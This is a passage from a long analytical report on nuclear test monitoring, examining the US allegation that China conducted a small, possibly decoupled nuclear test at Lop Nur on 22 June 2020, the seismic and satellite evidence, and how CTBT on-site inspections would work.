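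Seismologists can recover some of these with waveform matching. They take the recording of a known event as a template and slide it along the data from the same station. At each position, they calculate how closely the two match:

*C* = Σ *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / √(Σ *x*ᵢ² × Σ *y*ᵢ²)

Here *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are successive values of the template and the new recording. *C* is 1 if the two waveforms have exactly the same shape, even if one is much weaker, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Two events in nearly the same place often produce similar waveforms because their waves pass through the same rock. Matching can therefore reveal a signal too weak to trigger the ordinary detector, which responds only to an increase in strength.

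In Kitov and Rozhkov's study, one weak North Korean aftershock matched a recording of another aftershock at only about 0.09, but that was enough to stand out sharply from the noise. It matched a recording of a nuclear test about half as strongly. With recordings of the tests as templates, the study found three aftershocks that analysts confirmed but had to leave out of the reviewed bulletin because only two primary stations had recorded them. It then found one more with recordings of the aftershocks as templates.

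Kitov estimates that matching lowers the detection threshold about tenfold. If that refers to amplitude, the reduction equals one magnitude unit, or a factor of about 20 in yield. In earlier trials, the method added 50 to 70 per cent to the number of events analysts had found.

For stations within regional range, the template has to come from an event within a few kilometres of the target event, and it works best if both are of the same kind. China stopped testing before the CTBTO existed, so many of the network's stations have no recording of a Chinese nuclear explosion to use as a template. They may have recordings of nearby earthquakes, but the North Korean results suggest that templates made from these would be less sensitive to an explosion. Frequent earthquakes and mining in the region also make weak matches harder to trust, and an analyst still has to check each one.

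### The American experiment of September 2026

On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada site. NNSA (2026) said the experiment focused on detecting decoupled explosions, the type of test it accuses China of conducting in June 2020. Researchers measured seismic waves, sound and electromagnetic signals. They also released radioactive tracers to see whether gas would escape.

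The experiment was part of a series that *A multi-Physics Experiment for Low-Yield Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Myers, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) had described two years earlier. The researchers planned three explosions with identical charges in the same tunnel complex: one fully coupled, one fully decoupled and one partly decoupled. Using the same charge in similar rock makes it easier to measure how much of the difference in signal comes from the cavity. The researchers also wanted to compare how gas moves through rock that the explosions had damaged to different degrees.

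The fully coupled explosion took place on 18 October 2023 and was equivalent to 16.3 tons of TNT, according to the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions* (2024). Seismic instruments recorded it out to at least 300 km away. Myers and colleagues scheduled the fully decoupled explosion for 2026 and the partly decoupled one for 2027, so the September experiment was probably the fully decoupled one, although NNSA did not say so.

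NNSA called the experiment a success but gave no measurements in its announcement, so the decoupling factor is not yet public. The agency plans to use the data to check its models and improve its detection software. A measured factor would narrow the range of yields that a weak signal could represent under similar conditions. Scientists would have to adjust it for a nuclear explosion in different rock at Lop Nur, and the factor would not show whether China had used a cavity there.

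## The US allegations about Lop Nur and the event of 22 June 2020

In 2019 the United States suspected China of carrying out nuclear "tests or experiments". By February 2026 it stated as fact that China had set off a nuclear explosion at 09:18 UTC on 22 June 2020. The only evidence it has published for this claim is one weak seismic signal from a station in Kazakhstan.

### From "raise concerns" to "has conducted"

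American officials began voicing doubts about Lop Nur in 2019. According to PISM, the Polish research institute, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that year that China was preparing a low-yield test there. Rebeccah Heinrichs, who interviewed him on stage at the Hudson Institute in Washington at the time, remembers a weaker claim. In *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw* (2026), the transcript of a later Hudson event, she says he "raised questions" about whether China was keeping its moratorium. In August 2019 the State Department wrote that China had "probably carried out" several tests or experiments in 2018. The word "experiments" could cover subcritical ones, which the test ban allows, so even without "probably" the sentence would not have accused China of a nuclear explosion.

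The department's next report covered activity during 2019. It released a summary on 15 April 2020, and Beijing responded angrily, according to Tate's *US concerned about China's activities at Lop Nur nuclear weapons test site*. *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* (2026), an article on the defence news site TWZ, quotes the key passage. The department listed possible preparations to use the site all year, explosive containment chambers, extensive digging and a lack of openness, including the charge about blocked data from monitoring stations. It wrote that these "raise concerns regarding its adherence to the 'zero yield' standard". A laboratory could use the same chambers and tunnels for subcritical experiments, which the standard allows, so the list gave grounds for suspicion but did not show that China had violated the standard.

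The April 2021 report, the first under President Biden, covered 2020, including the month of the alleged explosion. Bugos and Masterson found that the department now based its concern only on possible year-round operation and a lack of transparency. It no longer cited the containment chambers, the digging or the suspected 2018 tests, and it made no public accusation about June 2020. A classified version may have included more. The reports of the following years also contained no new finding against China. TWZ found no mention of Chinese nuclear tests in the April 2025 compliance report or in the Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's armed forces.

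President Trump had by then gone further than either document. On 30 October 2025 he announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later he told CBS News that "China does test". His energy secretary, Chris Wright, played down the possibility that the United States would resume nuclear explosions.

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno made the accusation formally at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The official text is in DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*. Without qualifying either claim with "probably", he said that the US government "is aware that China has conducted nuclear explosive tests" and that China "conducted one such yield producing nuclear test on June 22 of 2020".

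DiNanno also said in the speech that the tests China had conducted included "preparing for tests with designated yields in the hundreds of tons". This confused listeners, because preparing for a test is not the same as conducting one. Some concluded that the explosion of June 2020 had a yield of hundreds of tons. *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations* (Zhou, 2026), an article in China's state press, reported it that way. A Wall Street Journal reporter later asked Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, whether China had actually carried out tests of that size. Yeaw replied that he had no more information to give.

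DiNanno did not explain why the accusation came more than five years after the event. A former senior official told CNN that the information had been declassified, according to a story carried by the Colorado television station KRDO. If so, the government may have known about the event for some time. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by Rodgers and Bermudez, published by the think tank CSIS, suggests another possibility, that US chemical explosions between 2021 and 2023 may have helped American analysts recognise a hidden test in older data.

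Politics may also have played a part. DiNanno introduced the accusation as an answer to people who had asked what Trump meant by "an equal basis". The administration needed an example of a Chinese test after October 2025, but not when it published the compliance report that April. The accusation could still be true, but this is a reason to judge it by the evidence rather than by the officials' apparent confidence.

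### What Yeaw disclosed

On 17 February, Yeaw gave an audience at the Hudson Institute details that outsiders could check. He said that station PS23, at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 UTC on 22 June 2020. PS23 belongs to the CTBTO's monitoring network, so the public US case relies on data that every signatory can obtain.

Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but an explosion. He said the signal did not fit the rapid sequence of charges that miners use, was "entirely not consistent with an earthquake", and was "quite consistent" with a nuclear test. But a chemical explosion of the same size and design would fit the signal equally well, and Yeaw did not discuss that possibility.

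Yeaw also claimed that the seismic graphs made it "pretty obvious" that the explosion was supercritical. They cannot show this, because seismometers do not detect chain reactions. If the United States knows that the event was supercritical, it must have other evidence. Yeaw said he had looked at "additional data", but when a Japanese reporter asked whether the finding relied on circumstantial evidence or on intelligence, he said he could only repeat what he had already said.

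Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) lists evidence that might support the US claim: pictures of a containment vessel before its installation, intercepted conversations among weapons scientists, or radioactive traces collected by an American sampling aircraft. US officials had not said whether they had any of these. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, notes that nobody had announced detecting radioactive products and says it is unclear why Washington is so confident.

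Yeaw said it was "impossible to tell" the yield from the magnitude, because the estimate depends on how well a cavity muffled the explosion. He mentioned decoupling factors of 20, 40 or more. But in September 2026, American officials told the Wall Street Journal that the event was a 10-ton explosion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

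The new figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that China used decoupling. Decoupling by a factor of 20 to 40 would make a 10-ton explosion look like one of a quarter to half a ton. The formula for hard rock at Semipalatinsk would give it a magnitude between 1.7 and 2.0, well below Yeaw's figure of 2.75. Without decoupling, a 10-ton explosion would have a magnitude of about 2.95, which is much closer. Perhaps the officials meant the apparent yield, not the true one. Otherwise they must think the cavity had little effect or the magnitude is wrong.

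Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, argues that a magnitude of 2.75 is far beyond hydronuclear testing and therefore more significant. The magnitude does not help to show that the event was a nuclear explosion. If it was, Schneider is right about its size, since even the lowest yield estimate, 3 tonnes, is more than a thousand times the 4 lb that the United States once wanted to permit.

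### Where the signal came from

On the day of DiNanno's speech, Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, responded that the network had not detected "any event consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. But in a second statement on 17 February, Floyd said that the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC. These data alone were not enough to assess the cause of the events with confidence.

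Osugi finds the change hard to explain and wonders whether American officials had been in touch with the secretariat. A simpler explanation is that Floyd was answering two different questions. His first statement responded to reports of tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes, before Yeaw had made a time public, and his second described what the network had recorded at one minute. The second statement is still weaker, because it left open what the two events were, whereas Floyd had at first denied that anything looked like a test.

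He placed them near 40.65° N, 89.22° E and 41.08° N, 89.63° E, about 59 km apart. Their distance from the test site can be measured from a known explosion, China's test of 5 October 1993, for which Fyen and Ringdal (1993) list an American estimate of 41.647° N, 88.681° E. Floyd's first point is about 120 km from there and his second about 100 km, both to the south-east. China tested in several parts of a large site, so the distances from other old tests would differ somewhat. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) also puts both events more than 100 km from the site.

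Some news stories give a much larger figure because of a misunderstanding. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) explains that 450 miles (720 km) is the distance from the station in Kazakhstan to the test site. NTD's *US Releases New Details on Alleged 2020 Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) instead put the explosion itself about 450 miles from the test grounds, which would place it outside Lop Nur.

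Floyd described the CTBTO's coordinates only as the vicinity of the events and gave no margin of error. If they were exact, Yeaw would be wrong that the event happened "right near the Lop Nur nuclear test site". But even for far larger explosions, location estimates can differ by as much as the distance between these coordinates and the site. For the 1993 test, which had a magnitude of about 5.9, one of the NORSAR locations that Fyen and Ringdal list is about 115 km from the American one. The published coordinates therefore don't show whether the event happened at the test site.

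The 12-second gap is also ambiguous. According to Science, two jolts so close together can come from an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, or from earthquakes. A collapse would have to happen where the explosion did, so the two estimated locations would have to be wrong by a combined 59 km. A collapse would also fit poorly with successful decoupling, in which the rock around the cavity should spring back rather than break. Yeaw spoke of "a singular explosion" and did not mention a second event. He could be right if the CTBTO's analysis split the waves from one event into two, but neither he nor Floyd has publicly said that this happened.

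### Explosion or earthquake

NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute, found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at the same minute. Its P waves were strong compared with its S waves, as expected from an explosion. But Liang reports that NORSAR concluded it "cannot confirm or refute the allegation".

It did not rule out an earthquake, mainly because the signal was weak and only one station recorded it well. An earthquake sends strong P waves in some directions and strong S waves in others, so a single station may lie where an earthquake looks like an explosion. Seismologists would need good recordings from several sides to check whether the P waves were strong in every direction.

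How clearly a station records a seismic event can depend strongly on its direction from the source. When an earthquake struck close to the test site in February 2022, stations in central Asia and Alaska recorded it most clearly, according to *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*. Stations in China, Europe and Australia had weaker signals relative to the noise, probably because of the directions in which the earthquake sent its energy. Analysts could compare many recordings of that much larger event, but they had almost nothing to compare the 2020 signal with. A small earthquake in the region would not be surprising either. Dengler (2026), a newspaper column titled *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe*, includes a map showing natural earthquakes from the 1990s as well as the Chinese tests of that decade.

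Yeaw's claim that the signal was "entirely not consistent" with an earthquake is thus stronger than the published data support. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, told NPR he would not call the evidence conclusive, according to OPB. Yeaw's additional data might justify more confidence, but other seismologists would need to see them.

If the event was an explosion, NORSAR estimates its yield at 3 to 15 tonnes, according to Osugi. By the Semipalatinsk formula, this corresponds to magnitudes of 2.6 to 3.1, so NORSAR seems to have taken Yeaw's magnitude and allowed for some error. The estimate does not account for decoupling, in which a cavity muffles the explosion. Liang cites the National Research Council's judgement that decoupling in rock reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. With decoupling, the true yield would therefore be between 60 and 600 tonnes.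 A test near 600 tonnes would have had real military use, while an explosion of 3 tonnes, the bottom of NORSAR's range, might have involved only conventional explosives.

Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, makes this last point in Science. He thinks a chemical explosion of a few tons could have produced the shaking. For the American accusation to be true, the event must have been an explosion and not an earthquake, been nuclear and not chemical, and come from the test site. Wright argues that nothing published so far shows any of these things.

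Ordinary blasting for new tunnels is an unlikely source, because construction crews might have needed hundreds of tons of explosive to reach magnitude 2.75. A single charge buried in rock, such as one set off to calibrate instruments, would reach that magnitude with far less.

### Searching for other recordings

After DiNanno's speech, Kitov searched the CTBTO network's data for events that the data centre in Vienna had missed. He did not yet know the alleged time, so he processed all of 21 to 23 June 2020 for an area that includes both of the CTBTO's locations. He used 76 earlier events as templates and looked for similar waveforms.

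The search produced 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00, and most came from places where the network had recorded activity before. Kitov concludes that mines and other industry probably caused most of them. Software assembled all 30, and no analyst has reviewed them, so some may not be real events.

Kitov does not match any of the candidates to 09:18, and his method was not well suited to that event. He chose templates from a grid with points 1.5 degrees apart, or about 170 km from north to south, so he may have had none close enough to the event for matching to work at PS23. The method also builds each candidate from signals that fit together across stations, so it may miss an event that only PS23 recorded well. His study is therefore not evidence for or against a nuclear test. A new search around the CTBTO's two locations, at the time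 Yeaw named, would provide better evidence.

The data centre's reviewed bulletin contains only one event in Kitov's search area on 22 June, a magnitude 3.87 event at 10:38 UTC, 80 minutes after the alleged test. Rodgers and Bermudez found what must be the same earthquake in the US Geological Survey's records, listed at magnitude 4.1 and roughly 200 km from the test site. They judged it unlikely to be related to activity there. They found no event at Lop Nur itself, but a public earthquake catalogue can easily lack one of magnitude 2.75.

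The best recordings of the event may be in China. The China Earthquake Administration runs a large network of seismometers that is mostly closed to foreigners. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University who has worked on test monitoring for decades, told Science that Chinese seismologists "surely have such data sets". He suggested encouraging China to point others towards them. Data from stations on several sides of Lop Nur could locate the event much more precisely and show whether its P waves were strong in every direction. Such data could come close to proving that the event was an earthquake. If the recordings instead pointed to an explosion, they still would not show whether it was nuclear.

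China's stations in the CTBTO network are less likely to help. Both of its primary seismic arrays were sending data again by 2020, but Lanzhou is about 1,400 km from the test site and Hailar about 2,500 km, and an event of magnitude 2.75 is hard to detect from so far away. Floyd did not name the stations used for his two locations, but since NORSAR had only one good station, probably neither Chinese array recorded the event clearly.

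China's failure to share its own recordings is only weak evidence against it, because China was already withholding this kind of data long before the accusation. Refusing a specific request for the recordings from 22 June would be stronger evidence, especially if the request allowed China to hide the exact positions of its stations.

### What satellite images show

Rodgers and Bermudez made the most direct search for visible signs of the alleged 2020 test. They examined Lop Nur's northern tunnel area, where China reportedly conducted underground tests of less than 10 kilotons before its moratorium. They compared commercial images from 26 March and 25 June 2020, the second three days after the alleged explosion. They saw no significant activity or change, including at Tunnel 5, where other analysts have noticed a good deal of work since 2020.

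The comparison does not rule out a Chinese test. According to the analysis, the test could have taken place elsewhere on the site, or in that tunnel without leaving a mark visible to satellites. A 10-ton explosion deep inside a mountain would not be expected to disturb the surface. Work could also have started and finished in the three months between the two images.

Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that Lop Nur suits decoupling because the site is "built into a salt lake". Salt is the best material for a large, stable cavity, but China's underground tests were probably not in salt. They took place near the village of Singer, about 100 km from the lake, where Liang notes that the rock was granite or another hard type. A cavity could be built in such rock, but the result would be harder to predict. The National Research Council considered uncertainty about how well a cavity would work a serious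 technical problem for anyone trying to hide a test.

Later images better support the claim that China is making preparations at Lop Nur. They show new tunnels and rigs about 30 metres tall for drilling vertical shafts. Renny Babiarz, a geospatial analyst at AllSource Analysis who has followed the construction for several years, told Science that two shafts from the past few years are "most likely" for nuclear tests that produce a yield. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, told NPR that China had also expanded its equipment areas and staff housing and dug at least one new tunnel.

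These images cannot show what China plans to do underground. The United States carries out subcritical experiments in old test tunnels in Nevada, and satellite images of that site would also show roads, buildings and spoil heaps. Deep shafts are more suspicious than tunnels, because small contained experiments do not require them. But a government may also dig shafts so that it can test quickly if others do, and digging them does not breach the test ban. Since the two shafts that Babiarz describes are recent, they support the charge about preparations more than the charge about June 2020.

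### What China could have learned from a small test

According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, US intelligence believes that the 2020 test helped China develop tactical nuclear weapons and ways of fitting several warheads on one missile. A seismic signal could not reveal that purpose. If FDD describes the intelligence accurately, the United States must either have other sources, such as intercepted communications or an informant, or have inferred the purpose from what else China is building.

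The value of a test would depend heavily on its size. Liang summarises the National Research Council's view that explosions below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons. Between 100 tons and a kiloton, a state could test better designs and compact warheads. It would learn much less from a hydronuclear experiment just above the critical point. A 10-ton test would thus have had some use for low-yield weapons, but a larger explosion would better fit the multiple-warhead explanation.

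Rodgers and Bermudez offer other explanations. China may have wanted to check that a warhead would not produce a nuclear explosion if its conventional explosives went off by accident. It may have wanted to learn how to recognise another country's hidden test, as the United States has done with chemical explosives. Or a safety experiment may have gone wrong. An American safety test in December 1957 had an unexpected yield of 500 tons and forced the evacuation of part of the Nevada site. Under the zero-yield standard, an accident would still count as a nuclear explosion, but it would be weaker evidence that China meant to cheat.

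These motives answer the objection that China would have had nothing to gain from a test, but they are not evidence that one took place.

### China's denials and the charge of a pretext

China rejected the accusation on the day of DiNanno's speech. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said in Geneva that China opposed "such false narratives" and blamed the United States for worsening the arms race, according to TWZ. *China* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CGTN, quotes the Foreign Ministry calling the charge a "political maneuver" in pursuit of nuclear hegemony. On 11 February the ministry's spokesman Lin Jian said that the accusation was "completely groundless" and that Washington was fabricating pretexts to resume its own nuclear tests.

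Lin spoke six days before Yeaw published the time and magnitude, so he could not have responded to the seismic evidence. A denial that addressed that evidence would be worth more. China could say, for instance, that it set off a chemical explosion that afternoon, or that its own network located a small earthquake. Without such details, outsiders can only compare one government's word with another's.

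Some evidence supports the charge that Washington wants a pretext. Trump ordered the resumption of testing more than three months before his officials accused China of a specific test. DiNanno then used the accusation to explain the order. Yeaw went further at the Hudson Institute and said that Chinese preparations for tests of hundreds of tons were "a basis" for American ones, although Trump had not yet decided what to do. He added that an "equal basis" did not mean a return to huge explosions in the atmosphere.

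But a government can use a true accusation as a justification just as well as a false one. American concern about Lop Nur dates from 2019, six years before Trump's order, so he did not invent it for this purpose. The United States also did not rush to use its supposed pretext, since the experiment it announced in Nevada in September 2026 used chemical explosives, not nuclear ones. Osugi considers the link between the accusation and any resumption of testing unclear. China's charge explains the timing of the accusation better than it explains the signal at Makanchi.

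Osugi reports that Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, responded to the order by proposing preparations for nuclear tests and said that Russia could carry them out at short notice on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. Lederer reports that at the United Nations in August 2026, the disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that even considering new tests was dangerous.

### The talks of 2026

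Yeaw said in February that China and Russia had "received cables" about the accusations, and that he hoped to discuss them in Geneva and Vienna. On 1 May the United States, Britain and France proposed talks among the five recognised nuclear powers on monitoring tests of any yield. By autumn the US administration had also been "quietly holding talks" with China about its growing arsenal, amid doubts that China was respecting the test ban, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026).

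The report appeared on 24 September, the day Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House. *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (Williams, 2026), a second-hand account, reports that the talks took place on the sidelines of international meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, and that Washington asked China to answer the accusation of secret tests. Nobody had confirmed that the two presidents would discuss the matter themselves.

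In October CNN reported that the two governments were considering visits to each other's nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). According to the Arms Control Association, CNN said that Washington had raised visits to test sites and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. On 9 October senior Chinese officials denied making such a proposal. The denial concerned the Chinese offer, so it leaves open whether the Americans had suggested visits to Lop Nur and Nevada.

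Officials of all five nuclear powers met in New York in the week of 5 October, but none of their governments has described the outcome. On 8 October Yeaw repeated the accusation against China at a public event there, in a presentation that several diplomats called "confrontational". The American invitation described the norm against testing as "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Yeaw acknowledged that the five powers had agreed in the 1990s to ban any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, but he objected that the monitoring network cannot verify a limit that low.

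In the talks, the United States can show China evidence that it does not want to publish, and China can explain the event without admitting anything in public. Public attacks make both less likely, because a Chinese official who then offered an explanation would seem to be conceding the point. As of November 2026, neither government had announced any agreement on data or visits.

### The claims and the evidence for them

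| Claim | Public evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2019: China "probably carried out" tests or experiments in 2018 | No technical details | "Experiments" may mean permitted subcritical ones, and the 2021 report dropped the claim |
| United States, 2020: activity at Lop Nur "raise[s] concerns" about zero yield | Digging, containment chambers, possible year-round use | Permitted experiments could need the same facilities |
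| United States, 2026: China "conducted" a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 | A magnitude 2.75 signal at PS23 | One good station, which cannot show that the event was nuclear |
| United States, 2026: China used decoupling to hide the test | None published | The later figure of 10 tons implies little or no decoupling |
| United States, 2026: China was preparing tests of hundreds of tons | Images of new tunnels and shafts | Images cannot show the planned yield, or whether China means to test first |
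| Floyd, 6 February 2026: no event consistent with a nuclear test | The CTBTO's network data | The network is reliable only from about 500 tonnes, and his second statement left the cause open |
| NORSAR: 3 to 15 tonnes if it was an explosion, but possibly an earthquake | Strong P waves compared with S waves | One weak recording, and no allowance for a cavity |
| Kitov: 30 candidate events in three days | Waveform matching with the network's data | No analyst has reviewed them, and none is matched to 09:18 |
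| Rodgers and Bermudez: no visible change at the northern tunnels | Two images, from March and June 2020 | A small underground test might leave no visible trace |
| China: it has kept its moratorium | No independent confirmation of a test | Its seismic records are mostly closed, and it has offered no public explanation of the signal |
| China: Washington wants a pretext for testing | Trump's order came first, and his officials link the two | American concerns date from 2019, and a useful accusation may still be true |

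## On-site inspection and why it cannot settle the dispute

The treaty's negotiators did not expect monitoring stations to settle every dispute. Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, told the Conference on Disarmament that the treaty's other tools, from consultation to on-site inspection, were meant for explosions too small for the stations to identify, "all the way down to zero plus". On-site inspection is the most powerful of these tools because inspectors can look for radioactive traces at the site.

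### From a question to an inspection

Under Article IV of the treaty (reprinted in CTBTO 2023), a state that suspects another of a nuclear explosion should, if possible, first ask it for an explanation. The other state must reply within 48 hours. The asking state can also ask through the Executive Council, ask again if the answer is inadequate, and then call a council meeting. The treaty does not specify how detailed an answer must be, so China could have met the deadline with a flat denial.

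A state may skip this stage and request an inspection, but it must explain why. The request must give the event's estimated time, position and depth, a map of the proposed inspection area, and "all data upon which the request is based". The evidence can come from the monitoring network, a state's own technical means, such as satellites, or both. Only technical information counts, which seems to exclude an informant's report. If the American case against China rests partly on secret intelligence, the United States would have to disclose some of it or make a weaker request.

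The deadlines are short because some of the evidence decays within days.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 hours after the request | The head of the CTBTO passes it to the accused state and asks for an explanation |
| 72 hours after being asked | The accused state replies |
| 96 hours after the request | The Executive Council votes |
| 6 days after the request | Inspectors arrive in the country |
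| 72 hours after arrival | Inspectors start work in the area |
| 25 days after approval | Inspectors send a progress report, and the council may stop the inspection |
| 60 days after approval | The inspection ends, unless the council extends it by up to 70 days |

An inspection needs at least 30 votes from the council's 51 members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The accuser and the accused may join the discussion without voting. If both held seats and neither voted, 20 of the other 49 members could block an inspection.

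The United States could not win a vote for an inspection with its allies alone. North America and Western Europe have ten seats, and Eastern Europe, a group that includes Russia, has seven. Even if all 17 voted in favour, it would need another 13 votes from Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Pacific. Many of those governments have close ties with China and might think one weak seismic signal is too little evidence.

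### What inspectors may do

The inspection area must be a continuous piece of land no larger than 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 km apart. The team can have up to 40 members, none of them from the accusing or accused state. The accuser may propose an observer. The accused state can refuse the observer, but the inspection report would record the refusal.

For the first 25 days, inspectors may take photographs, measure radioactivity, collect samples of soil, water and gas, and listen for aftershocks. They may also fly over the area for up to 12 hours in total, with little more than binoculars and cameras. If the inspection continues, they can use ground-penetrating radar, magnetic surveys and artificial seismic waves to look for cavities and broken rock. To drill for radioactive samples, they need the approval of 26 council members in a separate vote.

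Rules known as managed access let the accused state protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. It may cover equipment and limit sample analysis to checking whether relevant substances are present. It may also declare up to 50 square kilometres restricted, in separate sites of at most 4 square kilometres each. Inspectors can ask to enter a restricted site if they show that they cannot do the necessary work from outside, but the two sides must negotiate the terms.

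The accused state has the final say on access. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in other ways, and it may not use managed access to hide a violation. These rules would matter a great deal at Lop Nur, where the tunnels inspectors would most want to see are probably also the ones China most wants to keep secret.

### What China sought and what it accepted

China worried that other states would use inspections to spy on it. According to CISAC's summary of Zou's account, this possible abuse was one of two issues on which China held out late in the talks. China wanted approval of an inspection to require a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes. It accepted 30, halfway between 34 and a simple majority of 26.

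China also lost the argument over national intelligence, and in return got only a promise that members would study whether to add satellites and electromagnetic-pulse detectors to the shared system.

Other parts of the treaty address China's fears more directly. If the council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can charge the accuser for the preparations and suspend its right to request inspections. Managed access also gives China considerable protection, although all members have the same rights and other nuclear powers also had secrets to protect.

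China has since helped prepare for inspections. In 2013 it agreed to host a technical workshop on them in Yangzhou, according to the CTBTO. This suggests that China objected less to inspections themselves than to how others might use them, though hosting a workshop is far easier than admitting inspectors to Lop Nur.

### An imaginary inspection for June 2020

Suppose the treaty had been in force on 22 June 2020 and the United States had requested an inspection a week later. It would first have had trouble deciding where to send the inspectors. The CTBTO's estimated positions for the two small events are about 59 km apart, so no permitted inspection area could include both. Each is also at least 100 km from the known test location used earlier for comparison, so an area around that location would include neither.

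The location of the June 2020 event is very uncertain. For North Korea's first nuclear test, which 22 stations recorded at magnitude 4.08, CTBTO gives a zone of uncertainty of 880 square kilometres. That is nearly the size of the largest permitted inspection area. The June 2020 event was much weaker, and only one station is known to have recorded it well, so its zone would probably be far larger than inspectors could search.

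American intelligence might have pointed to a particular tunnel. But the treaty requires inspectors to search the area where the event occurred, so China could have cited the CTBTO's coordinates to argue that the test site was the wrong place. The United States could have requested several inspections in turn, but China would not have had to accept two at once, and each would have needed its own vote.

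Meanwhile, the best radioactive evidence would have been decaying. After time *t*, the fraction of a radioactive substance that remains is 2^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is its half-life. In this example, inspectors could have started work 16 days after the event, and a standard inspection would have ended around day 71. The table applies the formula to four possible traces.

| Trace | Half-life | Left after 16 days | Left after 71 days | Left in December 2026 |
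|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-133 | 5.2 days | 12% | Less than 0.01% | Effectively none |
| Argon-37 | 35 days | 73% | 25% | Effectively none |
| Ruthenium-106 | About 1 year | 97% | 88% | About 1% |
| Caesium-137 | 30 years | Nearly all | Nearly all | 86% |

Xenon-133 and argon-37 are gases that can seep to the surface after an underground nuclear explosion. Fission produces xenon-133, while argon-37 forms when neutrons from the explosion strike calcium in the surrounding rock. Argon-37 lasts long enough to be especially useful to inspectors, but if they had searched three areas one after another, for 60 days each, only about 6 per cent of it would have been left when they reached the third.

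Caesium and ruthenium last longer but mostly stay underground, so inspectors might have had to drill for them. Caesium alone would prove little at Lop Nur, where China carried out dozens of earlier tests. Ruthenium could help date the debris, because almost none would remain from a test in 1996.

Aftershocks would probably have been less useful. The CTBTO detected more than 50 aftershocks from North Korea's last test, some of them six years later, but that test had a magnitude of 6.07 and moved the ground about 2,000 times as much as the June 2020 event. A well-decoupled explosion would also break little rock. Inspectors might find the cavity needed for decoupling, which would last for years, but they would still need radioactive evidence to show that anyone had used it for a nuclear test.

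Fresh fission products or unusually high levels of argon-37 would have been strong evidence against China. Finding nothing would have been harder to interpret, because it could have meant that there was no test, that the inspectors searched the wrong place, or that the gas stayed underground.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that China tested. If an inspection has only a 20 per cent chance of finding evidence of a real test, a negative result lowers the analyst's estimate to about 44 per cent. If the inspection has a 90 per cent chance, the same result lowers it to about 9 per cent. A negative result could therefore have largely cleared China, but only if inspectors had searched the right tunnel promptly.

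Floyd was thus too optimistic when he said in CTBTO (2025) that an inspection would remove "any chance of doubt or misinterpretation". That might be true after a large explosion in a known place, but after a small one whose location was uncertain, the council would have had to judge China on an inconclusive report.

### Why no state can request an inspection

No state can use these rules until the treaty enters into force, so each of the nine Annex 2 states whose ratification is still needed helps to keep inspectors out.

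The United States accuses China of a secret test and complains that nobody can verify the ban, but by not ratifying the treaty, it helps to block the inspections that would strengthen verification. China calls the accusation groundless, but it has also not ratified the treaty, which would give it a formal way to show this. Russia, India and the other holdouts share responsibility for blocking the inspections.

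Even if all nine states whose ratification is still needed ratified now, inspectors probably could not investigate the June 2020 event. The sole purpose of an inspection is to find out whether an explosion violated Article I, and an explosion before the treaty's entry into force could not have violated it. Ratification would help with future accusations, but to settle this one, China and the United States would have to agree on a voluntary arrangement, which the treaty does not prevent.

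### The rehearsal in Namibia

The CTBTO's latest large inspection exercise began in Namibia's Erongo region on 10 October 2026 and was due to last until 20 November. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that it involved about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, with a temporary base in the coastal town of Swakopmund. Sri Lanka was going to host it but withdrew in February 2025.

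*N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) reports that the teams searched about 900 square kilometres for sites the organisers had prepared. The area was close to the largest the treaty allows. The exercise also tested how well field teams, the base and a support centre in Vienna worked together. The CTBTO had held only two exercises of this kind before, in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

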